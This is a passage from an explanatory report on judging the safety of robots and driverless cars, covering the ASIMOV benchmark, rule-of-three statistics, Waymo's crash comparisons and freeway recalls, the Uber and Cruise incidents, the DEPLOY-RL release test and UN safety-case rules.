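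*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) introduced the successor, ASIMOV-2.0, which has three parts:

- written scenarios based on hospital injury reports
- images paired with safety instructions that state physical constraints, drawn from a classification inspired by industrial robot standards
- generated videos of situations that lead to injury

The written part of the test described in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) requires a model to name the most likely injury in a scenario, judge whether an action would raise, lower or remove the risk, and rate the severity of the potential injury. Separating these questions is useful because a model may recognise a danger and still misjudge how an action affects the risk.

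The benchmark's realism has limits. Hospital reports record accidents that happened to people, and robots may cause kinds of accident that people don't. Google's own models generated the images and videos, which could favour models trained on similar material. Most importantly, the benchmark tests answers to questions, and a correct answer does not guarantee a correct movement. A model may answer that a knife should be handed over handle first while the part that controls the arm holds out the blade. In their survey of contact tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that vision-language models still misjudge forces, tolerances and which part of an object a limit applies to.

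The best argument for relying on a model's judgement is that no list of rules can cover every danger in an ordinary kitchen. A fixed filter protects only against the dangers written into it. A model trained on a huge amount of text and images has at least some information about most household dangers, including ones its designers never considered.

However, nobody knows how often the judgement fails in a given home, and the rate may change with each new version or with the wording of the request. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot with 99% reliability would make 100 mistakes in 10,000 movements a day. Most would be harmless, but if ten of those movements a day could injure someone, the same reliability would mean a dangerous mistake every ten days. Showing with 95% confidence that such mistakes happen less than once a year would take about 11,000 representative test cases without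 an error, far more than a few hundred benchmark questions.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a layered approach in which the model reasons about safety before acting and conventional systems handle tasks such as collision avoidance. A sensible rule for combining them is that the model may add restrictions but never remove them. For example, it could lower the speed limit near a toddler or refuse to lift a pan, but it could not raise the maximum bath temperature at a resident's request. Its false alarms would then mostly cause delays, though the rule would not prevent harm when the model misses a danger or wrongly refuses to bring someone the right pills.

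## Fleet records and how much driving proves

A fleet in service covers millions of miles, so its records can include events too rare to appear in a robot experiment, which usually lasts minutes or hours. The records can support a claim about how often an event happens only if the number of times it could have happened is also known.

### The rule of three

Suppose a car has the same small probability p of a fatal crash in every mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still plausible after n miles without a fatal crash, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

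(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n miles with no events, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is about 3/n. The rule also works for hours, flights or meetings with pedestrians, and it gives the figure of three million failure-free hours for a person detector.

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report. The American death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so the required distance without a death is 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

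Measuring the death rate to within 20% takes much more driving, because it requires observing about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Ladkin, 2025), a post to a system safety mailing list, points out that aerospace researchers had published similar work almost 25 years before Kalra and Paddock.

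Waymo, the driverless taxi company that grew out of Google's project, has almost reached the first figure. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, and was adding about 4 million a week. At that pace, it would reach 8.8 billion miles in about 40 more years.

The 275 million miles have to be free of deaths, however, and Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes by the time they had driven 127 million. In one, according to The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and a different car then struck the rider.

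*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports a calculation by the Berkeley researcher Matthew Raifman, who divides Waymo's 127 million miles by two deaths. The result, about 64 million miles per death, is worse than the national average of about 80 million. The Argument replies that Waymo's figure should instead be compared with how often a human-driven vehicle is in a fatal crash, which is about once every 56 million miles because many fatal crashes involve several vehicles. On that basis Waymo looks slightly better, but with only two events the 95% interval runs from about a tenth of the human rate to three times it. Waymo agrees that it has too few miles for a conclusion about deaths.

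### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Injuries are common enough to compare. Waymo publishes its own analysis of injury rates per million miles, covering Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta up to June 2026.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
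| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The Waymo counts come from crash reports that US law requires, and include crashes that were the other driver's fault. The human benchmark comes from police crash records and state mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Because busy districts have more crashes per mile, Waymo's analysts weight each part of a city by how much its cars drive there. They can't adjust for the time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

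They also raise the human injury rate by nearly half to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and gives a reduction of 82%.

The reduction varies with the type of crash. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but they had 15. The reduction was smaller for front-to-rear crashes, where they had 88 instead of the expected 169.

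### Objections and independent evidence

Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transport technology, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. Waymo does let anyone download its crash list, mileage and benchmark counts, so others can repeat the calculation, but they can't easily check unpublished information such as how often remote staff help the cars.

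The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, published an independent analysis six months later, summarised in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. Smart Cities Dive reported the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a 68% reduction. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

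By city, the crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the fleet drove few miles. Deciding which crashes a person would have reported also takes judgement, and a stricter or looser standard would change the result.

Another objection is that driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people are there to be hurt. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, notes that about half of Waymo's California mileage is without passengers. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect on severity across all US operators. Among the crashes compared, 28% of those with driverless cars injured somebody, against 66% of those with human-driven cars. Excluding empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, so occupancy explains about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy in empty cars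 too, and that the reduction in airbag deployments is just as large as the reduction in injuries. This is a good answer to the claim that empty seats explain the whole benefit, but they probably explain part of the reduction in injuries.

Liu also objects that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, so the comparison is fairer than this objection suggests, but its result can't be extended to freeways. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The cities in the analysis also have little snow.

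Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that a safety claim should include the role of remote staff. Waymo points to an outside audit that found its remote assistance in line with industry practice. Such an audit doesn't establish how many crashes the staff prevented, so the record describes the cars and their remote staff together.

Human drivers as a group include drunk and exhausted people, and many human drivers have old cars, so they are an easier benchmark than drivers of newer cars. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re compared Waymo with both groups, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population, and 86% and 90% fewer than cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Researchers retracted a New York safety analysis that made a comparison with professional drivers because of discrepancies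 in the city's crash data, according to an editor's note on a Gothamist article by Nessen (2026).

### Other operators

The companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but without mileage it could not calculate a crash rate for either company. AGI Friday's blog post *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* tallies Tesla's robotaxi incidents, but its figure for driverless miles is a guess because some rides had a safety driver.

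Because mileage data is missing, Jang compares the mix of crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal. Without Waymo the figure is 14, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to 45. So the other companies' cars also seem to be hit more often than they hit others in these crashes, although this doesn't show how often they crash.

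### Why a low crash rate does not show that a constraint holds

A fleet can have a low average injury rate even if its cars always break a particular rule. Suppose, for illustration, that a car meets a closed lane once every 10,000 miles and always enters it, and that one in a thousand of these violations injures somebody. This would add 0.1 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77, and its cars would still have 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

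Violations should be measured against the number of closed lanes the fleet has encountered. If there is one every 10,000 miles, the fleet would encounter about 27,000 in 271 million miles. If the cars respected every one, the rule of three would put the violation rate below one in 9,000. For a situation that arises once every 5 million miles, the same fleet would have only about 54 encounters, and the violation rate could be as high as 5.5% even with a perfect record.

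Even these bounds require someone to count violations that cause no injuries. In December 2025, Waymo issued a recall because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Most such violations cause no crash, so they don't appear in crash tables. During a power cut in San Francisco the same month, many of its cars stopped and blocked intersections. Koopman describes the conflict between average gains and specific unsafe behaviour as "a central tension point right now".

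Waymo argues that a fleet of its size regularly meets difficult situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and that its crash rate would be higher if it couldn't handle them. This argument is persuasive for situations that are common and likely to end in a crash if handled badly. It doesn't cover rare situations, or rules that a car can usually break without consequences.

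One solution is to create the situations deliberately. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system demonstrated 6 of 14 driving competencies and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. A test like this can present a system with hundreds of closed lanes in a week, but the test designers have to think of each situation first.

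### Software updates

A fleet's mileage comes from many versions of its software. Koopman says companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because the old record might not apply to the new version. Waymo replies that splitting the data reduces statistical power, that researchers routinely pool data from different systems, and that recent miles make up most of its total.

Human drivers in Waymo's areas have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If the mileage count were reset for each new software version, then by the rule of three that version would need about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it does better than human drivers. This would take three and a half weeks if the whole fleet ran the new version. For fatal crashes, which human drivers have at a rate of one per 56 million miles, it would take about 42 weeks, and Waymo would probably have changed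 the software again by then. Resetting the count is therefore practical for serious injuries but not for deaths. The public would also be exposed to the new version while the evidence accumulates.

### Interventions, near misses and crash reports

Companies can learn faster from events that are more frequent than injuries.

| Record | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions by a person or safety filter | Frequent, and often possible before a crash | Depends on how early the supervisor steps in |
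| Near misses | Can measure the margin on a particular constraint | Somebody has to choose the threshold and show that it predicts harm |
| Mandatory crash reports | Every operator has to file them | No mileage, and no violations without a crash |

An operator can halve its intervention count without changing the policy by telling supervisors to wait longer before intervening. Counts are therefore most useful for comparing policies under the same supervisors, as in the sidewalk test of two delivery-robot policies.

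Near-miss counts depend just as much on definition. On dry paving, the delivery robot stops 26 cm from an obstacle that it detects at 1.2 m. Every such stop counts as a near miss if the threshold is 30 cm, but none does if it is 25 cm. The count is evidence about safety only if researchers have shown that machines with more near misses also have more collisions.

Reporting rules also affect crash reports, even though these seem more objective. Until June 2025, US operators had to report even a scraped undercarriage as a crash. The threshold is now higher, so a fall in reports after that date may not mean safer driving. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

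Jang found that the data fields that look most useful can mislead. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle was towed, and in 159 only its crash partner was, although the automated vehicle was usually the stationary one that got hit. This is probably because fleet operators tow any car that can't resume driving by itself. Operators also record driverless trips differently from one another. Waymo enters "None" for the driver and Cruise entered a remote operator, so a search for "None" from 2021 to 2024 returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other.

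The most useful record for checking a constraint would list each time a machine encountered a situation where the constraint applies, whether it violated the constraint, and which software version it was running.

### Accepting or rejecting a policy before release

*DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes a statistical test that a company can use to check whether a new policy is acceptable before it reaches the street. The company first writes a deployment contract, which states the mix of conditions the policy will meet, the highest acceptable failure probability (5% by default) and the fallback controller.

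The test then searches simulated conditions, such as sensor noise and delay, for the boundary between success and failure. It samples most heavily where the result could change the decision. A neural network turns the findings into a risk score p̂ between 0 and 1. To allow for the network's mistakes, the test adds a margin q and applies this rule:

- Deploy the policy if p̂ + q ≤ 0.05.
- Reject it if p̂ > 0.05.
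- Otherwise abstain, and let the fallback controller run the machine.

The margin comes from conformal prediction, the ranking method that can also set a filter's margin. The team scored 500 other policies and ran each under the contract's conditions to check whether it was unsafe. A safe policy gets an error of 0, and an unsafe one gets 1 − p̂, which is large if the network rated it as safe. For a 10% error level, q is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors.

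Suppose 40 of the 500 policies are unsafe and the network gave each of those 40 a score of 0.7. They each have an error of 0.3 and the other 460 have an error of zero, so q is zero and the test can approve policies. With 60 such unsafe policies, q becomes 0.3 and the test can't approve any policy, because the network underestimates danger too often.

The guarantee is

P(deploy and unsafe) ≤ 0.10

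This bound limits how often the test approves an unsafe policy, as a share of all the policies it examines. If the test approved only a fifth of them, half of the approved policies could be unsafe without exceeding the bound. The bound also applies only if the new policy comes from the same kind of training as the 500. A company that trains a hundred policies and submits the one with the best score violates this condition.

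Jang and colleagues tried the test on simulations of a paper mill and a chemical plant. It reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. Of the policies it approved, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. When the real conditions differed from the contract by 30%, the share of unsafe approvals rose to 19.4%, and regular recalibration reduced it to 9.2%. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for a robot on a pavement, where conditions are harder to list than in a paper mill.

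A run counts as unsafe here when a weighted score of violations, worst-case results and recovery time falls too low, so a run with some violations can still pass. A company that needs a hard constraint would have to count any violation as a failure.

The rule of three offers a simpler test. If a policy completes 60 random runs under the contract's conditions without failing, its failure rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. But a policy with a true failure rate of 2% would pass only about 30% of the time. DEPLOY-RL's more complex method is worthwhile if it approves more of the good policies without also approving many bad ones.

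### Delivery robots, drones and humanoids

Outdoor tests of other machines are tiny compared with Waymo's mileage. The learned drone policy that flew 589 m without a crash could still, by the rule of three, crash as often as about once every 200 m. The drone that completed all 15 of its forest missions could fail on up to 18% of them. Results for humanoids and delivery robots also come from small sets of staged tests rather than records of service.

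A comparison like Waymo's needs a human benchmark as well as enough mileage. Police records don't normally include one pedestrian bumping into another, so there is no obvious human rate to compare with a delivery robot's. The same problem applies to a household humanoid, but its operator could still publish hours of use, the number of times it came within reach of a person, and every contact above the force limit. Those figures would test the constraint directly.

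## Incidents in which a constraint failed

Fleet records can show that machines broke a rule, but usually not why. Investigators work that out by reconstructing individual events from logs, video and design documents. In two of the best-documented cases, one pedestrian was killed in 2018 and another was seriously injured in 2023. In the most recent case, on California freeways in 2026, Waymo reported no injuries but lost its permission to drive there.

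### Uber in Tempe, 2018

A basic constraint on any car, not to hit a person in the road, failed in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. A Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the street. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its report on the crash in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 110 m away. The car could have stopped from 44 mph in about 28 m by braking at 7 m/s², but it hit her at 39 mph.

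The software classified the pedestrian in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving into the car's path. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross away from a marked crossing.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. But Uber's engineers wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms, so they had programmed a one-second delay in which the system would check the hazard or the human operator could take over. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow down gradually, which is what it did in the last 0.2 seconds. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the software recognised the emergency, it would have hit the pedestrian at roughly 17 mph, assuming no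 lag in the brakes.

Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the test system was driving. When Volvo later simulated the crash with that braking active, the car avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and hit at below 10 mph in the other three. Although Volvo had an interest in that result, it strongly supports keeping a separate, simpler safety function running beside a complex driving system.

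The only remaining protection was the operator, who was looking at her phone. The Safety Board named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor. Uber then removed the delay, let the car brake hard even when that could only make a collision less severe, made the system predict that pedestrians might cross outside crosswalks, and kept Volvo's emergency braking on.

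### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

After a collision, a driverless car has to reach a safe state without causing further injury. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then part of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m at up to 7.7 mph.

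A car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, so pulling over is often sensible. Cruise's software chose to pull over here because it had mistaken the impact for a collision with the side of the car. According to a technical review that Cruise's lawyers commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent, the pedestrian's legs were visible to one of the car's side cameras, but the software did not keep track of her. The manoeuvre worked as intended but should not have been allowed to start in that situation.

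California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise then recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash. The company later admitted that its report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, had left out the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

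### Amazon's drones in Arizona, 2025

Delivery drones have to avoid obstacles, including new ones. On 1 October 2025, two Amazon drones flying one after the other hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The drones have onboard obstacle detection, but it did not prevent either collision.

Amazon briefly paused deliveries in the area. It said an internal review had found no problem with the drones or the technology behind them, and it added visual inspections of the landscape for moving obstructions such as cranes. If the review was right, every part worked as built, and the fault lay in Amazon's assumptions about what the drones would encounter. The new inspections would still miss a crane put up after the area was checked.

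### Waymo's freeway incidents, 2026

A car must stay out of a freeway lane closed for roadworks, even when the lane looks empty, because there may be people and machinery in it. In its recall filings for 2026, Waymo reported 24 incidents in which its cars failed to stay out. The dates in the table come mainly from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filled in, and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

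| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past signs for closed ramps into roadworks |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates the software, and starts returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
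| 9 November | Three more incidents |
| 11 November | The DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles |

The spring incidents had at least two causes. In Phoenix, the cars did not recognise the signs. In the Bay Area, according to the filing, they drove between the cones because the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both. A passenger there told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

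Software that works exactly as written can still have the wrong priorities. For example, if a planner assigns a penalty of 10 points to crossing a line of cones and 12 to merging into a tight gap, it will cross the cones whenever the only gap is tight. Raising the penalty for crossing cones fixes this case, but not one in which the car has failed to detect that the lane is closed. The penalty also can't be unlimited, because entering a closed lane may occasionally be the only way to avoid a crash.

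Waymo's June update dealt with both causes. It made the car better at recognizing roadworks, gave them higher priority, and slowed the car when it detected that it might be in them. Waymo also made better use of information about planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. At the end of July, *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again* (Holt, 2026) reported that freeway service was returning.

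The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the November filing, which describes a software update on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered lanes that workers had closed with cones.

This appears to be the incident on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, that the DMV later cited. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the incident to 5 November, but KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places it in the previous week, which fits the filing. The date matters because the three cars should already have had the new software by 9 November.

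Another car broke a different constraint a day after the Burlingame incident. California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, using patrol cars to hold back all the traffic behind them, when the Waymo tried to pass. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked its way, and Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of it to make it slow down. Neither gives a technical cause. The software may have treated the patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle, which a car is normally allowed to overtake.

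### The order, the pause and the November recalls

The DMV changed Waymo's permit on 11 November and announced the change on 17 November. A spokesman told KQED that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering active construction zones. The department also cited the traffic break and noted that the new incidents happened despite the restrictions and corrective action that followed those of 18 May. The DMV set no date for the cars' return, but Potter said Waymo must first show that they reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

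The order applies only in California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The company said it was doing so to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Rides on ordinary streets continued, as did freeway tests with trained staff at the wheel.

Waymo said the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries, called them "largely isolated incidents", and described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology. Its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that comparison excludes freeways. It is also hard to call the incidents isolated when there were 24 in seven months and the problem returned after a recall.

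One of the two November recalls covers closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed, and Rivers reported on 30 November that the company was still working on one. Waymo has temporarily stopped letting its cars drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. This constraint is much easier to enforce than "stay out of closed lanes" because it needs only a map and an accurate position. It does not address closed lanes on city streets, although the cars usually meet those at lower speeds.

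The other recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, and a collision followed. Waymo had completed the related software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

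### Four ways for a constraint to fail

These cases fall into four groups, and each needs a different check before release.

| Failure | Example | Check that might have found it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody specified the constraint | Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crossing | Compare the specification with how people really use the street |
| The machine did not perceive that the constraint applied | Waymo's cars drove past ramp-closure signs in Phoenix | Test many kinds of closure, including badly marked ones |
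| The design overrode the constraint | Uber's one-second delay held back emergency braking | List everything that can delay, outrank or switch off the constraint |
| The safe state was not safe | Cruise's car pulled over with a woman underneath it | Start the manoeuvre from many different crash situations |

One crash can belong to several groups. In Tempe, Uber's software had no rule for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, misclassified Herzberg, and then waited a second before responding. Correcting only the classification would have left the delay in place for later emergencies.

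A safety filter helps with only some of these failures. A filter that uses the same person detector or map as the driving policy will miss the same people or closed lanes. Volvo's emergency braking could have helped in Tempe because it had its own sensors and did not need to determine whether Herzberg was a cyclist.

Reviewers can easily miss overrides because each one usually has a good reason. Uber's delay prevented needless hard braking, which can cause a rear-end collision, and a freeway driver should normally avoid other hazards. Engineers who check a constraint therefore also need to check the features that can override it, even when a different team wrote them for comfort or traffic flow.

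A constraint can also fail by ending too early, as some of Waymo's other recalls show. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus, or began to, and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had evidently responded to the bus but did not wait long enough.

The hand-signal collision seems similar. If an officer tells a driver to wait and a lorry then hides the officer, the driver still has to wait. The specification for either case should therefore be "remain stopped until the release signal", and losing sight of the officer should not count as a release. The car also needs a rule for when the officer has left, or it may wait forever.

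A constraint can also fail when a vehicle detects a hazard but responds too weakly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that, on faster roads, might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that might be too flooded to cross. A test of detection alone would not have revealed this fault.

### What an investigation can establish

An investigation can establish how a failure happened. The Tempe logs record the software's output at each moment, and investigators could use them to calculate what earlier braking would have achieved. A single well-documented case is also enough to disprove a claimed hard constraint. If a developer states that its cars never enter closed lanes, the three cars among the cones near Burlingame disprove the claim, even if the rest of the fleet has driven millions of miles.

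The evidence usually belongs to the company, however, and outside investigators depend on receiving all of it, as Cruise's incomplete report shows. Waymo wrote its own recall filings, and the "and/or" in them leaves unclear how many of the May incidents came from poor recognition and how many from wrong priorities. An engineer needs that breakdown to judge the remedy.

Investigations are much weaker evidence of how often constraints fail. Calculating a failure rate from Waymo's 24 incidents requires the number of closed lanes its cars encountered, and the recall form has no field for that number. Incidents are also more likely to become known when a passenger or another driver films them.

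The 24 incidents are not independent either. Seven happened on one day in one region, and three more on another day. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same set of cones, so the number of different closures that the software failed to handle may be well below 24. This is worse for the workers behind the cones than independent errors would be, because several cars in a row can drive into the same confusing closure.

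In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver by then. One event in 5 million miles is consistent, at 95% confidence, with any rate from one per 0.9 million miles to one per 200 million, so the estimate must have come mainly from modelling.

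The same shortage of data makes it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, published in June, Koopman criticised the company for repeated quick fixes that were followed by more incidents and then recalls, first with flooded roads and school buses and then with roadworks. He argued that Waymo should have started investigating the problem after the first Phoenix incident on 11 April. Later events support his criticism. The roadworks problem returned in October, and Claims Journal reports that NHTSA is now examining whether the school-bus update failed, since most of the violations came after Waymo said the fix was in place.

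Waymo had eight closed-lane incidents in the 37 days before its update of 6 November, or about one every 4.6 days. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed about 14 days without an incident, with the same amount of freeway driving, to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 28 days to show that it had halved. Because the incidents come in clusters, the real figures are probably higher. Staged closures on a test track would show sooner whether the update worked, without putting road workers at risk.

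## Safety cases and the approval of driverless vehicles

A regulator has to judge a driverless vehicle's safety before it goes on sale, and no single kind of evidence is enough for that. Developers therefore combine their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. British regulators have required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after the fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

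### A safety case for the delivery robot

A safety case starts with a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false. Engineers split it into smaller claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test result or a proof. They also give an argument for why the evidence supports the smaller claims and why these together support the original claim. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or mean that the evidence does not support it.

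For the delivery robot, the main claim could be: "On paved footways in the city centre, in daylight and without snow, the robot stops before reaching a person standing in its path." If a safety filter limits the robot to 1.65 m/s and the friction coefficient is 0.2, the robot can stop within 1.2 m, the distance at which it detects obstacles.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
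| The friction coefficient is at least 0.2 | Measurement: skid tests on many footways in different weather | Ice, or wet leaves of a kind the team never tested |
| The brakes act within 0.3 s and can use all the available grip | Measurement: timed stops with the heaviest load | An overheated motor, or a slower computer after an update |
| With that friction and delay, the filter always stops the robot within 1.2 m | Proof | A downhill slope, or a command that bypasses the filter |
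| The detector reports a person at 1.2 m or more | Trial: people of many kinds stand in the robot's path | Somebody unlike the people in the trial, such as a crouching child |
| These claims stay true in service | Service record: a log of every stop, with the software version | Contacts that nobody reports |

The slope is a serious defeater because few streets are level. On a descent of only two degrees, the robot needs 1.34 m to stop. The team would have to lower the speed or add a slope limit to the operational design domain.

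The case also shows where the evidence is weakest. Suppose friction is too low in one stop in 2,000, the brakes are late in one in 10,000 and the detector misses one person in 1,000. The chance that the robot fails to stop is then at most the sum of these, 0.0016, or one encounter in 625, whether or not the failures are related. A robot that meets one person an hour and works ten hours a day could fail about every two months. Most of the total comes from the detector, and supporting even its figure of one in 1,000 at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 trials without a miss.

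A reviewer should also question the main claim, because it covers only people who stand still. If a pedestrian may walk towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, the robot has to slow to about 0.6 m/s or detect people from 2.9 m away. More tests with people standing still would not reveal this problem.

### What the UN rules require

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted two instruments on automated driving, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Their technical requirements are the same, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report carried by CTV News. Neither instrument was written for pavement robots. The UN Regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

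The safety case is central to both. The manufacturer has to show that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk in its operational design domain. The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities through which it finds and controls risks from development until the last vehicle leaves service. Internal and external auditors check that system.

The evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The manufacturer must show that its simulations are credible and explain their limits. The authority can demand demonstrations or further tests.

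The driving requirements themselves are short. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an article from a law firm, quotes the draft that the UN working party on automated vehicles approved in January 2026. In these quotations, ADS stands for automated driving system:

- "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision"
- the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events" that matter for driving
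- "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity"

Later changes to the draft UN Regulation were mostly editorial but also affected fallback and data recording, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), an entry in a database of regulatory documents.

In practice, the rule on causing collisions is closer to a probabilistic constraint with no stated probability than to the hard constraint its wording suggests, because the safety case only has to show that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The rule on severity is more specific than it looks. Under the new wording, a manufacturer could hardly defend the design of Uber's test car in Tempe, which braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision.

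The system must also be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs lets manufacturers choose how to show this. They may compare the system with a model of a reference driver, assess its behaviour directly, or combine approaches, and the guidance does not rank these options. At 50 km/h, a reference driver who reacts in 1.5 s travels about 10 m further before braking than one who reacts in 0.75 s, so modelling the slower driver makes the test easier to pass.

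### Monitoring and fallback

After approval, the manufacturer still has to monitor its vehicles in service, investigate safety-related events, report them to the authorities and use the results to update its list of hazards. Each vehicle needs a data recorder that investigators can read through a standard interface.

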